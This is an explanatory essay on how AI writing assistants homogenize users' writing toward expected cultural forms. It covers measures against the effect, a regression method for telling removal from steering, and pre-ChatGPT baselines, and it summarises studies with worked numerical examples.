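# Measuring whether measures against AI homogenization steer writers toward expected cultural forms

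## Homogenization in assisted writing and the measures against it

People who write with the same AI assistant tend to produce more similar texts than they would alone, an effect researchers call homogenization. When the assistant favors the habits of one culture, writers from other cultures drift toward those habits too. Developers and researchers have proposed measures against homogenization, but a measure can appear to succeed while only replacing one outside influence on writers with another.

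In an experiment with Indian and American writers, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, found that the first festival their AI assistant suggested was always Christmas. A developer could change the assistant so that it always suggests Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, to an Indian writer beginning an essay on her favourite festival. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. In its writing experiment, 24 Indian participants wrote alone and 91 received suggestions from an AI model. One of the models, Sarvam-M, which its developer built for Indian users, typically suggested Diwali.

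Testing whether a repaired assistant leaves writers freer means asking whether it brings their writing closer to what they would have written with no assistant. Counting Diwali suggestions is not enough. Of the 24 Indians who wrote without AI in the 2024 experiment, three chose Christmas, and an assistant that always offers Diwali would push against that choice. It would not help a writer who had Eid or Onam in mind either. For those who would have picked Diwali anyway, what matters is how they describe it. *Fluent but Foreign*, by Agarwal and colleagues, compares assisted essays with essays that Indians wrote alone. When the researchers told Sarvam-M that its user was Indian, every first suggestion of a food, festival or public figure was Indian. Yet the finished essays hardly changed. They scored 0.578 for similarity to the unassisted essays, against 0.575 for Sarvam-M without that instruction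 and 0.559 for GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI.

### How an assistant produces a suggestion

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. In a writing assistant, the prompt usually contains the developer's instructions and what the user has typed so far. To produce a phrase, the software picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

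An invented example shows how this favours the common answer. After "My favourite festival is", a model gives Christmas a probability of 0.6, Diwali 0.3 and Onam 0.1. An assistant that shows only the likeliest word will show Christmas to every writer, although the other two have a combined probability of 0.4. The software can also draw at random, and a setting called temperature controls how far the draw favours the likely words. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 0.5, the probabilities become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, so Onam comes up on average once in 46 draws instead of once in ten. At T = 2, they become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19.

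A language model's word probabilities are uneven even before the temperature is adjusted, because they follow the frequencies of the training text, which for most models is largely Western. Developers then tune the model on human ratings, and raters tend to prefer familiar text to novel text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. The result is mode collapse, a concentration of output on a few familiar answers. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) measured this with a test that asks for words as unrelated to one another as possible. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up 25.5 percent of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the thirty most common words in all three model families. When many people write with the same model, this concentration can carry over into their texts. *PersonaMail* (2026) cites an experiment in which people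 who wrote argumentative essays with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, produced essays less varied in words and ideas than people who wrote alone.

How much the model influences the text depends partly on the interface. In the 2024 experiment, inline suggestions of at most ten words appeared in grey after the writer had paused for a tenth of a second. The writer could press TAB to accept a suggestion or keep typing to dismiss it. The writer's own words kept entering the prompt, and the model did switch to Indian suggestions once the preceding text had an Indian context. A fully generated draft, by contrast, sets the content, order and tone before the writer has written a sentence. *Content-Driven Local Response* (Zindulka, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that this pushes people into the role of editor. In its study of email replies with 126 participants, a design built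 around sentence-level help preserved more variety of content than full reply generation did.

Comparisons of this kind need a number for how alike two texts are. The usual tool is a text embedding, a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings receive similar lists. The 2024 experiment used 3,072 numbers per essay. Cosine similarity then compares two such lists, a and b, as directions in space:

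cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The essay scores above are averages of this quantity. It reflects topic as well as style, so two essays on Diwali score as similar however differently their writers express themselves. It also matches human judgment only imperfectly. Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, asked annotators whether pairs of AI responses differed meaningfully, and embedding distance correlated with their answers at about 0.8.

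### What the measures change

An assistant's influence on a text depends on which style it moves the text toward and how strongly. Some measures against homogenization weaken this influence, and others change the style. The new style usually comes with an expected form, meaning a wording, style, topic or reference that a model typically produces when it is told, or infers, a writer's culture.

The simplest measures give fewer suggestions or give them later. An interface can wait for a longer pause, or until the writer has finished a paragraph. A warning can have a similar effect. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people rely less on suggestions when the interface describes the AI's values. These measures don't introduce a new expected form, but they leave the old one in place, so the suggestions a writer still accepts lead toward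 the same expected forms as before, such as Christmas.

Other measures make the output more varied. The oldest is raising the temperature, but *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), a review, cites evidence that this does not restore the variation that models lose when they train on synthetic text. Prompting adds more variety. In verbalized sampling, the prompt asks the model for several answers together with their probabilities, and the software draws from that list. Jain and colleagues tell the model which elements to vary, such as genre or point of view. Without such instructions, the models they tested tended to use rivers when asked for a metaphor about time. None of these measures specifies a culture, so they need not introduce a cultural form. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) describes homogenization as a mismatch between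 what a model generates and a distribution it ought to reflect, so a measure can add variety without bringing the output any closer to the variety of a real group of writers.

Multilingual prompting is a useful example because it uses cultures to increase variety. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) rewrite one English question in several versions, each with a cue such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant" and written in the matching language. They give the model one version at a time, translate the answers into English and combine them. For comparison, they also test "multicultural" prompting, which keeps the cues but leaves everything in English. Both methods have a fuller form that adds a persona with a name, a birthplace and a favourite food.

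The main experiments tested four models in English, Chinese and Japanese. The models gave a view on contested social norms in one task and named people in a given profession in the other. The diversity score was the entropy of the answers, H = −Σ p log p, divided by its largest possible value, where p is the share of answers in each category. The score is 0 when every answer is the same and 1 when the answers are spread as evenly as possible.

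With the short cue, using multiple languages instead of only English roughly doubled the entropy of answers about social norms. For instance, the entropy of the reasons GPT-4o-mini gave rose from 0.127 to 0.299. For names, entropy was only about 1.1 times as high. Using multiple languages added much less with full personas. Wang and colleagues report a gain of 1.09 times on social norms, excluding two outliers, but their published scores give an average closer to 1.36 for the same cases. The size of the gain is therefore uncertain, though its direction is the same in all four models. In their preliminary trials, changing the language without adding a cultural cue did not raise diversity.

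In a further test, which bears more directly on expected forms, annotators checked whether the Chinese names in the answers belonged to real people in the relevant profession. When the prompt was in English with a short cue mentioning China, 77 of 105 names did, compared with 92 of 105 when the prompt was in Chinese. The English prompt therefore produced 28 names that merely sounded right, which is almost a pure example of an expected form.

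These results concern the models' answers, and nobody in the study used the models to write. The entropy score also pools the versions. If the Chinese, Japanese and English versions each gave a different fixed answer, the pooled score would be high even though each culture was represented by a single opinion. An assistant that offered each writer only the version for her own culture would then give her only that opinion.

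One explicit measure against homogenization is to tell the model the user's culture. This is easy to do, and *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) recommends that assistants adapt their communication style to a user's cultural background. But it also builds in an expected cultural form, because the model often has only a country's name to go on, and there is evidence that models have narrow representations of many cultures. For a user identified as Indian, for example, Sarvam-M offered Indian food with "spices that tell a story".

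Another measure adapts suggestions to the individual writer rather than the writer's country. Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that assistants ask for writing samples. In examples from *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a creative story as the sample led to suggestions full of metaphor, and a grant proposal led to suggestions about algorithms. Without a sample, the suggestions used stock words such as "leverage". Suggestions adapted this way carry over the writer's past style, or the model's summary of it, which may not suit the occasion, as when a storyteller needs to write to her landlord. If the system asks for a personal profile and the most informative line in it is a nationality, the system is again adapting to the country.

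Training on local or minority-language text seems the most thorough remedy, but its effect depends heavily on the text used. In *Fluent but Foreign*, Agarwal and colleagues compared Indian models with the general models they were built from. On questions about Indian etiquette that named only the country, Sarvam-M scored 35 percent and its parent model scored 61 percent. Several of the Indian models were trained on machine translations of English instructions, which may explain why Sarvam-M suggested a barbecue to a participant writing about India's Independence Day. Native text is usually in the standard form of the language. *BERnaT* (2025), a study of models for Basque, points out that filtering text for quality can exclude dialect and informal writing. Its models did better when they were trained on social media and historical sources as well as standard text.

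### Removal and steering

A measure results in removal if it lets people write as they would have unassisted, and in steering if it moves them toward the forms the model associates with their culture. Because both terms describe effects on people's writing, a measure can't be classified by its design alone. For example, an instruction to favour Indian topics may let one writer return to Diwali after the old assistant had led her to write about Christmas. The same instruction may lead another writer, who meant to write about Eid, to write about Diwali instead.

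Group averages can hide the second case. Suppose that 60 of 100 Indian writers would choose Diwali unassisted and the other 40 would choose among a dozen other festivals. With the repaired assistant, 90 choose Diwali, so at least 30 people have given up the festival they would have chosen. Yet Christmas is no longer over-represented, Diwali is the most common choice, as it would be without assistance, and a reader would say that the essays seem Indian. A measure can also steer writers in one respect and have no effect in another. For example, it can change which foods people mention but leave the phrasing around them as generic as before.

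Steering is sometimes welcome. Someone who grew up abroad and is learning to write in a grandparent's language, for example, may want to know what is typical. But when a developer reports steering as the removal of homogenization, people whose writing differs from the expected form are left out of the results as well as the text.

### Minority languages

The distinction matters most where a language has few writers and little text. *The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for building dialect resources with AI, explains that models favour frequent forms, in practice those of the prestige variety, so their output for a dialect drifts toward the dominant norm. Training data for a widely written language at least includes many ways of writing, but a model's expected form for a small language may rest on a handful of sources and may be the standard of a textbook or a neighbouring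 majority language.

The problem is worse in languages with few writers. Where only a few thousand people actively write in a language, a single assistant may serve many of them, and its preferences can then shape a noticeable share of new text, whereas English writers read a great deal that no particular assistant has touched. The new text may also be used to train the next model. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) describes this loop for Hakka, a Chinese language under pressure from larger neighbours: AI rewriting reduces dialect features, people reuse the rewritten text, and later resources cover less of the language. The paper presents this as a plausible mechanism and doesn't claim to have shown that it is happening. It also says that assistance could lead people to write more in a minority language without much loss of variation.

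For a language with little AI support, a culture-fitted assistant may be the only one worth having, since the alternative is often an assistant that handles the language badly and drives its users to write in another one. Refusing to fit assistants to a culture is therefore not a safe default. But if a study wrongly reports that the fitting removed homogenization, the error is hard to correct later, because each year of assisted writing leaves less unassisted writing for comparison.

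## Turning the question into a testable comparison

To tell removal from steering, an evaluator has to separate how strongly an assistant pulls on people's writing from the style it pulls toward. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) represents these with separate symbols and derives the consequences. The paper is mathematical theory with synthetic simulations. It contains no data from human writers, and its parameter values are not estimates. Its equations are still useful because they predict different results for removal and for steering, and a writing study can check which occurs.

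### Writers and models as distributions

The framework starts from a list of linguistic features, such as word choices, sentence constructions and connecting phrases. It represents a writer's style as a probability distribution over this list, a set of shares that sum to one. The model's style, q, is a distribution over the same features in the text it produces for a given class of prompts. Thejaswi and colleagues chose distributions rather than single points because people write differently for different tasks and readers, and a model's style changes with the prompt.

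Each writer i has a preferred style rᵢ, which stays fixed, and a current style pᵢ, which can drift. In every round of assisted writing, the current style moves a fraction αᵢ of the way toward the mixture

(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ + λᵢ q

where λᵢ is the pull. At a pull of 0 the writer keeps the preferred style, and at 1 she takes over the model's. If the model never changes, each writer's style converges to this mixture. A writer with α = 0.05 covers half the distance in about 14 rounds.

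If all writers have the same pull λ, the difference between any two of them changes from rᵢ − rⱼ to (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ). A pull of 0.4 therefore leaves 60 percent of every difference between writers, whatever the assistant's target style is.

The framework also covers a model that its developer keeps retraining on what people write with it. After each round, q moves toward a weighted average of the writers' current styles, in which wᵢ is the weight of writer i's text. The model settles at

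q* = Σ wᵢ(1 − λᵢ) rᵢ / (1 − Σ wᵢλᵢ)

If all writers have the same pull, the model settles at the weighted average of their preferred styles, and the difference between two writers is again (1 − λ)(rᵢ − rⱼ). Retraining therefore moves the target without changing the spread. If the pulls differ, the writers who are pulled least influence the model most. Suppose two writers contribute equally to the training data. One prefers 5 uses of some expression per 100 words and has a pull of 0.8, and the other prefers 11 and has a pull of 0.2. Their preferences average 8, but the model settles at 9.8.

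The finding that retraining doesn't change the spread assumes that the pull stays fixed. In *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), the pull changes as outputs change. Users in the model decide how much to tell an AI about what they want, weighing the effort against how well the result suits them. The outputs then determine the next AI's assumption about what users want. As outputs narrow, an unusual result takes more effort to get, so more people settle for the usual one, and outputs narrow again. If everyone uses the AI and preferences stay within fixed bounds, outputs can collapse to a single point. If people can opt out and work alone, some variety always remains. A spread measured with this year's assistant may therefore not hold for the next one, even if the developer makes no deliberate changes.

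Personalized models preserve more of the difference between writers. Thejaswi and colleagues model this by giving each writer a separate model, which receives a share ρ of its feedback from that writer's own text and the rest from everybody's. The difference between two writers then ends at (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) of its original size. With a pull of λ = 0.4 and ρ = 2/3, that is 82 percent instead of 60, and with ρ = 1 the difference keeps its original size.

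The simulations follow 100 artificial writers with ten abstract features over 200 rounds. They measure diversity by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of writers:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖x) + ½ KL(q‖x)

Here x is the midpoint of the two distributions and KL(p‖x) = Σ p log(p/x). The divergence is 0 for identical styles. With personalized models, diversity began at about 0.175. It ended at about 0.057 when ρ was 0 and at 0.171 when ρ was 1. In an appendix check where all writers had the same pull, the fixed and the retrained model left exactly the same differences between writers, yet the Jensen–Shannon figures differed by about 0.007. The divergence depends partly on where a set of styles lies, so it can show a change in spread when only the target has moved. Squared distances and standard deviations don't have this problem.

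### A weaker pull or a new target

The mixture holds for each feature separately, including one that can be counted. In this invented example, the feature is politeness markers, such as honorifics and softening phrases, in the emails of one cultural group. Without an assistant, members average 8 markers per 100 words, with a standard deviation of 3. With an assistant, the group average becomes (1 − λ) × 8 + λq and the standard deviation becomes (1 − λ) × 3.

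| Assistant | Pull λ | Target q | Group average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Default | 0.4 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| Default with a weaker pull | 0.1 | 2 | 7.4 | 2.7 |
| Culture-fitted, target too high | 0.4 | 10 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| Culture-fitted, target at the group average | 0.4 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.8 |

Removal weakens the pull, while steering keeps the pull and changes its target. In this example, steering does better on the group average but worse on the spread. The assistant with a target of 8 restores the average completely but leaves the spread at 60 percent of its old value. The assistant with the weaker pull leaves the average 0.6 short but keeps 90 percent of the spread. Two members of the group who would use 5 and 11 markers on their own use 4.7 and 10.1 with the weaker pull, and 6.2 and 9.8 with the target of 8. Steering therefore makes the less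 formal writer more formal and the more formal writer less so.

A model can settle at a group's average without anyone aiming for it. This happens when the model serves only that group, its developer retrains it on the group's own assisted text, and all members have the same pull. Group averages alone therefore cannot be used to distinguish removal from steering.

Comparing the standard deviation as well as the average helps, but it can still miss the assistant's effect on individual writers. Suppose a developer makes the assistant draw a new random target for each text, with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. At a pull of 0.4, the variance of the assisted texts is 0.36 × 9 + 0.16 × 36 = 9, which gives a standard deviation of 3. The average and spread now both match unassisted writing, but the writer who prefers 5 markers still averages 6.2. The overall spread hides this shift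 because part of it comes from the software's random draws, which are unrelated to the writers. To detect the shift, an evaluator has to compare texts by the same person.

### Recovering both quantities from paired texts

If each participant writes once with the assistant and once without, the evaluator can plot the assisted score against the unassisted score and fit a straight line:

assisted score = λq + (1 − λ) × unassisted score + error

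The slope is 1 − λ, and the target is the intercept divided by λ. In the example, the default assistant gives a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 0.8, so the pull is 0.4 and the target is 0.8/0.4 = 2. With the weaker pull, the slope is 0.9 and the intercept is 0.2, so the target is still 2. The assistant with the target of 10 gives a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 4. The assistant with random targets gives a slope of 0.6 and an intercept of 3.2, so its pull of 0.4 is visible even though the average and the spread look normal. The target is also the score at which the line crosses the diagonal of equal scores, so a writer who already has that score comes out unchanged.

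The target is hard to estimate precisely when the pull is small. An error of 0.3 in the intercept shifts the estimated target by 0.75 markers at a pull of 0.4 and by 3 markers at a pull of 0.1. The imprecision also matters less when the pull is weak, because the target then has little effect on writers.

The regression rests on assumptions that the theory does not supply. Thejaswi and colleagues derive the mixture as the end point of many rounds, whereas a writing study usually covers one session. Applying their formula to one session assumes that a single assisted text is already such a mixture, and that the pull is about the same for every writer. Castro and colleagues give a reason to doubt that the pull is uniform. In their model, users with common preferences accept the AI's default output, users with less common ones make an effort to correct it, and the most unusual users work without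 it. The users whose text ends up farthest from their preferences are those between the most ordinary and the most unusual. If writers behave this way, the points would follow a curve that is nearly flat in the middle and steep at both ends. Because extreme scores count most in fitting a straight line, the slope would understate the pull on ordinary writers. An evaluator should therefore plot the points and fit the line separately for low, middle and high scorers.

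Without the regression, measuring how much closer each writer has moved to the assistant's style would confuse the strength of the assistant's pull with the writer's starting distance. Linguists who study how speakers grow alike in conversation often use a similar method, which compares the change in absolute distance between a speaker and a conversation partner. Sanker and Cohen Priva (2019) examine this method in *Limitations of difference-in-difference for measuring convergence*. In the example, a writer who prefers 3 markers drops to 2.6 with the default assistant, and one who prefers 14 drops to 9.2. The second has moved twelve times as far, although the pull on both is 0.4. A group that starts far from the default would therefore seem more easily led than one that starts close to it.

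### Correcting for a noisy unassisted score

One unassisted text is an imprecise sample of how someone writes. The same person may use 6 markers on Monday and 10 on Thursday, depending on the recipient and on chance. Noise of this kind in the unassisted score makes the slope shallower, an effect that statisticians call regression dilution. Morgan, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Reflection on modern methods*, explain it for medical measurements such as blood pressure. Write the reliability of the score as

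R = variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of the noise)

The estimated slope is then R times the true slope, provided the noise is random and unrelated to the true score.

The error is dangerous here because it looks like steering. If R = 2/3, the regression slope for the assistant with the weaker pull would be 0.6 instead of the true 0.9. The group averages are 8 and 7.4, so the intercept would be 7.4 − 0.6 × 8 = 2.6, which implies a pull of 0.4 toward a target of 6.5. A measure that had removed most of the pressure would seem to have left it in place and moved the target close to the group's average. Even comparing two unassisted texts by each writer would give a slope of 0.67 and a target of 8, which would look like steering toward the group's own average.

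Researchers can correct the slope by having some participants write without assistance twice, estimating R from the two scores, and dividing the slope by R. In the example, dividing 0.6 by 2/3 gives back 0.9, and recomputing the intercept with this slope gives back the target of 2. Morgan and colleagues provide a formula for how many people need to repeat the measurement. If the correction factor 1/R is about 1.5, estimating it to within 20 percent with 95 percent confidence takes 67 people, and estimating it to within 10 percent takes 267. The pull in the example could then lie anywhere from 0 to 0.28 with 67 people, or from 0.01 to 0.19 with 267. Both ranges exclude the uncertainty in the slope itself, so a study with a few dozen writers can at best tell a strong pull from a weak one.

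The repeat texts should come from different days. Using data from UK Biobank, a large British health study, Morgan and colleagues calculated that averaging two systolic blood pressure readings from the same visit lowered the correction factor only from 1.55 to 1.50, which suggests that most of the variation arose between visits. Two emails from one sitting may likewise resemble each other more than they resemble the writer's usual emails, which would make R too high.

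### Assistants fitted to the individual

A slope near 1 can mean either that the assistant has little influence on the text or that it writes much of the text in the writer's own style. Suppose the assistant has a personal target for each writer, made up of 90 percent her own style and 10 percent a shared style, and this target has a weight of 0.8 in the final text. The slope is then 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. An assistant that pulled every writer toward the shared style with a weight of 0.08 would produce the same line.

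In this third outcome, the person's style survives although the model wrote most of the text. This is neither removal in the ordinary sense nor steering toward a cultural form. Researchers cannot distinguish it from removal using the regression, but they can with a record of AI reliance, because the software can log how much of the final text came from the assistant. The distinction matters because the style score does not capture everything an assistant can influence. For example, an assistant may reproduce a writer's honorifics and sentence rhythm perfectly and still choose the festival she writes about.

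Existing tools probably fall well short of a 90 percent match. The system in *Who Owns the Text?* has a language model summarize the writer's sample in five characteristics, such as tone, formality and sentence structure, and adds these to the prompt. So short a description leaves out much of what distinguishes two people with the same tone and formality. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) measured what is lost when an assistant rewrites a finished text. They trained programs to recognize authors from their original writing, then tested them on rewritten messages. For 50 bloggers, a program sensitive to style identified the right author for 81.5 percent of the original messages, but for only 15 percent after the assistant had rewritten them for clarity and professionalism. Even when told to preserve the author's voice, the assistant removed most of what made the author recognizable.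 The main rewriting model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a current model may follow such an instruction better. Heavy rewriting by two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini Flash, reduced recognition nearly as much.

Attribution of this kind is a useful second test for individual fit, as long as the program does not simply recognize topics. In Malik and Awan's collection of news articles, where each journalist covered a fixed beat, rewriting lowered the same program's accuracy by only one percentage point, because the topic still identified the author. When they shuffled the words in the texts at random, the style-sensitive program's accuracy fell from 71 to 20.5 percent, while the accuracy of an embedding model that mostly captures meaning fell from 38.5 to 36 percent. An evaluator who relied on the embedding model would miss much of the loss of style.

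Training can do more than prompting, but it may reintroduce the shared target. *FAVoR* (2026) studies models that many authors adapt jointly and that must then continue new prompts in each author's style. Joint training can make the continuations more competent while erasing the differences between authors. On blog and Reddit text, adding a component specific to each author preserved more of the individual style. This fits the theory that the share of feedback from the writer's own text determines how much of the difference survives.

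### What to compare assisted writing with

So far, "unassisted" has meant what people write today without AI help. An evaluator could also use writing from before language models were common as the baseline, or ask what the writer endorses on reflection. These three standards test different things, and an assistant can pass one and fail another.

Using today's unassisted writing as the standard measures what the assistant does to a text now. The same people can write on comparable tasks with and without the assistant, in random order, as the regression requires. No other standard comes as close to showing what a person would have written without the assistant. However, regular users may have picked up the assistant's habits. In Thejaswi and colleagues' framework, a writer's own style drifts toward the mixture, so a regular user's unassisted text already contains some of the pull. If the group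 in the example had drifted halfway, its members would average 6.8 markers without assistance instead of 8. A measure that brought assisted writing back to 6.8 would then count as removing the pull completely.

A pre-AI baseline shows how far the group's writing has moved since language models came into wide use, and whether a measure moves it back. It can reveal the drift from 8 to 6.8 markers, which no comparison among today's texts can. But language changes for other reasons too, so the baseline can't show how much of the 1.2-marker drop is due to AI. Treating it as the standard may also hold people to forms they have happily given up, and an assistant that restored the style of 2021 emails would itself be steering them. Old texts also usually come from other people writing for other purposes, so building a usable corpus takes a lot of matching.

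Where old texts by known authors exist, Malik and Awan's method offers a partial way around the pairing problem. They took three collections of texts that predate generative AI and ran them through newer assistants, so each author's original, written without AI, can be compared with an AI-revised version. The method measures the changes an assistant makes but leaves out the writer, who in real use would accept some and reject others.

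Endorsement measures whether the writer is willing to stand behind the text. The case for it is that style belongs to the writer, and a writer who welcomes steering has no reason to accept her unaided draft as the measure of success. But people can endorse a text without noticing what has changed. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 participants edited AI drafts of personal texts, such as wedding vows and apology letters, until the drafts sounded like them. By an automatic measure of style, the edited texts remained closer to the model's writing than to the participants' own unassisted writing. They were also closer to other participants' edited texts. Yet the participants rated their edited texts as no less representative of their style than what they had written alone.

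Baumler and colleagues leave open two explanations for that result. The participants may have overlooked traces of the model, or the automatic measure may detect features that people don't regard as part of their style. If the second explanation is right, correcting the participants would mean telling them what they sound like. The unassisted samples also came from different writing tasks, so the measure probably understated how much of each writer's style survived. The participants gave their ratings right after editing, without an unassisted version of the same text for comparison, so the ratings don't amount to reflective judgments.

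Thejaswi and colleagues add an objection that would apply even to fully informed writers. They give each writer a reward for writing close to the model's style, with weight b, a penalty for departing from the writer's preferred style, with weight c, and a benefit from being different from others, with weight θ. If all writers have the same weights and b is larger than 2θ, each will choose a pull toward the model's style of (b − θ)/(b − θ + c), but the best pull for the group is (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c). With b = 3, c = 2 and θ = 1, these are 0.5 and 0.33. The individual choice is higher because a difference between two writers benefits both, but each considers only her own benefit when giving it up. All members of a group could therefore endorse their own assisted texts and still regret how similar the group's writing has become.

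It is unclear how far this result applies to cultural groups, because it assumes that writers differ from the model in unrelated directions. Members of one culture may well differ from a Western default in the same direction. In that case, as Thejaswi and colleagues point out, one writer's conformity can make another more distinctive. The simpler objection, which doesn't depend on this result, is that a writer can knowingly endorse a text that steers her toward an expected form. Her endorsement is good evidence that she finds the steering acceptable, but it cannot show whether steering took place.

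## Building a baseline from writing that predates AI

To build a pre-AI baseline, an evaluator chooses a cut-off date and collects older texts that match today's in genre, topic and kind of author. The evaluator then estimates how the writing was already changing, because today's texts have to be compared with where that trend would have led. A mistake at any step can create a difference that has nothing to do with AI or hide AI's effect.

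### Date, matching and trend

The usual cut-off is 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. The cut-off applies to the date someone wrote a text, which for a journal article can be a year before publication. Machine translation and predictive keyboards are older than ChatGPT, so an earlier cut-off is safer for a group that relied on them.

Matching matters because a change in who writes can look like a change in how people write. Suppose a forum has two kinds of writers in equal numbers. One kind averages 5 politeness markers per 100 words, the other averages 11, and the variance within each kind is 4. The variance over all posts is then 4 + 9 = 13. If the first kind grows to 80 percent of the forum, the overall variance falls by about 25 percent, to 4 + 0.8 × 0.2 × 36 = 9.76, even though nobody writes differently.

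Following the same writers over time avoids this. In *Writing in Symbiosis*, Doshi and Li (2025) followed 2,100 people who posted on the chat platform Discord both before and after ChatGPT's release, and sampled their messages so that the mix of topics was the same in both periods. Their main measure was how much better a recent language model predicted a text than a model trained only on pre-2022 text did. A clustering program sorted most of the writers into three groups: 370 had moved toward AI-like text, 442 had kept or increased their distance from it, and 866 had changed their style only moderately while writing more about AI. Averaging over everyone would have mixed these opposite changes. However, this method leaves out everyone who joined or left the platform between the two periods.

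Estimating the trend requires several years of data. Suppose a phrase appears in 10, 10, 10, 11 and 12 percent of a group's texts from 2018 to 2022. A line through the last two years projects 15 percent for 2025, while a line fitted to all five projects 13.1 percent. If the observed share in 2025 is 15 percent, the first projection implies no excess and the second implies an excess of about two percentage points. The pandemic began in the middle of these years and changed what many people wrote about, so an evaluator should report how much the result depends on the years chosen.

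### Variety before and after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) applied a trend comparison to 778,311 texts. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026. The texts were stories from a Reddit creative writing forum, local news articles from the American site Patch, and abstracts in two fields of computer science from the preprint server arXiv. All three collections start in January 2018. The Reddit and arXiv texts run to November 2024, and the Patch articles stop a year earlier.

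For each month, the researchers calculated how much the texts differed in complexity. They used five measures, including the ratio of distinct words to all words and the average distance between grammatically linked words, and averaged the five variances. They then fitted a discontinuous growth model, a regression that allows a trend to jump and bend at a known date:

variance = b₀ + b₁ × Time + b₂ × Onset + b₃ × Post

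Time is measured from the start of the data. Onset is 0 before ChatGPT's launch and 1 afterwards, so b₂ is the sudden jump at launch. Post is the time since the launch, so b₃ is the change in slope.

| Texts | Slope before launch (b₁) | Jump at launch (b₂) | Change in slope (b₃) | Granger test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | −0.0008 | −0.04 (not significant) | −0.0014 | p = 0.036 |
| Reddit stories | −0.0002 (not significant) | +0.42 (not significant) | −0.0021 | p = 0.002 |
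| Patch news | +0.0003 | −1.41 | −0.0022 | p = 0.114 |

The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, with a slope of −0.0008. After the launch, the slope steepened by 0.0014 to −0.0022. More than a third of the later decline therefore continues the earlier trend, but someone who simply compared abstracts from before and after the launch would have attributed all of it to AI.

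The last column shows whether the share of AI-written text helps to forecast the variance. A Granger test compares a forecast based on the variance's own past values with one that also uses past values of the AI share. Sourati and colleagues estimated that share with Binoculars, a program that classifies a text as AI-written if it is unusually predictable to a language model. The AI share improved the forecast for the abstracts and the Reddit stories. This makes an AI effect more plausible, but it doesn't exclude a third cause, such as an influx of new authors that raised the AI share first and lowered the variance later.

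For Patch, the improvement was not significant. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may have protected the news articles. But the test could easily have missed a real connection, because it used the previous 20 months of both series and had only 71 months of data, which left 8 degrees of freedom. The growth model's result for Patch is also hard to interpret. Most of the decline is a sudden drop when ChatGPT launched, whereas reporters presumably adopted it gradually, so a change at Patch itself could have caused the drop. The later change in slope is barely significant (p = 0.049).

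### Old texts revised by newer models

Using each old text as its own control, as in Malik and Awan's study, removes the problem of changing authors and topics. Sourati and colleagues drew 1,000 texts each from the Reddit and arXiv collections, all from before ChatGPT, and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. The researchers used twelve neutral instructions, such as to rephrase a text or improve its clarity. The rewrites stayed close in meaning to the originals by an embedding measure, with 87 percent of similarity scores above 0.95.

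The researchers report that the variance of complexity fell by a statistically significant 21 to 50 percent. The detailed results they give for two of the instructions, "rephrase" and "syntax and grammar", are a little less uniform. Variance fell in eleven of the twelve combinations of model, instruction and text type. Ten of those falls were significant, including one of only about 18 percent. In the remaining combination, where Llama 3 corrected the syntax and grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23 percent.

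If the mixture from the previous section holds for complexity, the variance after rewriting is (1 − λ)² times the original variance. Falls of 21 and 50 percent then correspond to pulls of about 0.11 and 0.29. These estimates are rough because random variation in a model's output adds variance, which hides part of the pull. An evaluator who has each original and its revision could instead fit the regression line and estimate both the pull and the target. The numbers can't be assumed to hold for current assistants, since all three models are old and newer ones may edit more or less heavily.

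Sourati and colleagues also examined the direction of the changes by training classifiers to predict authors' traits from their original texts, then applying them to the rewritten versions. Accuracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by about 0.06 on average. For the age of speakers in the US Congress, it fell from 0.351 to 0.260, barely above the 0.244 expected from guessing. After rewriting, the classifiers more often labelled authors as older, male and Democratic, including authors who were Republicans. This pattern resembles a shift toward a common target. But the classifiers were trained only on unassisted text, so human readers might not misjudge the authors in the same way.

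These experiments lack a record of how the writers would have revised the texts themselves. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a corpus that has one. In 2021, 86 university students wrote essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' own second drafts provide the baseline for revision without AI.

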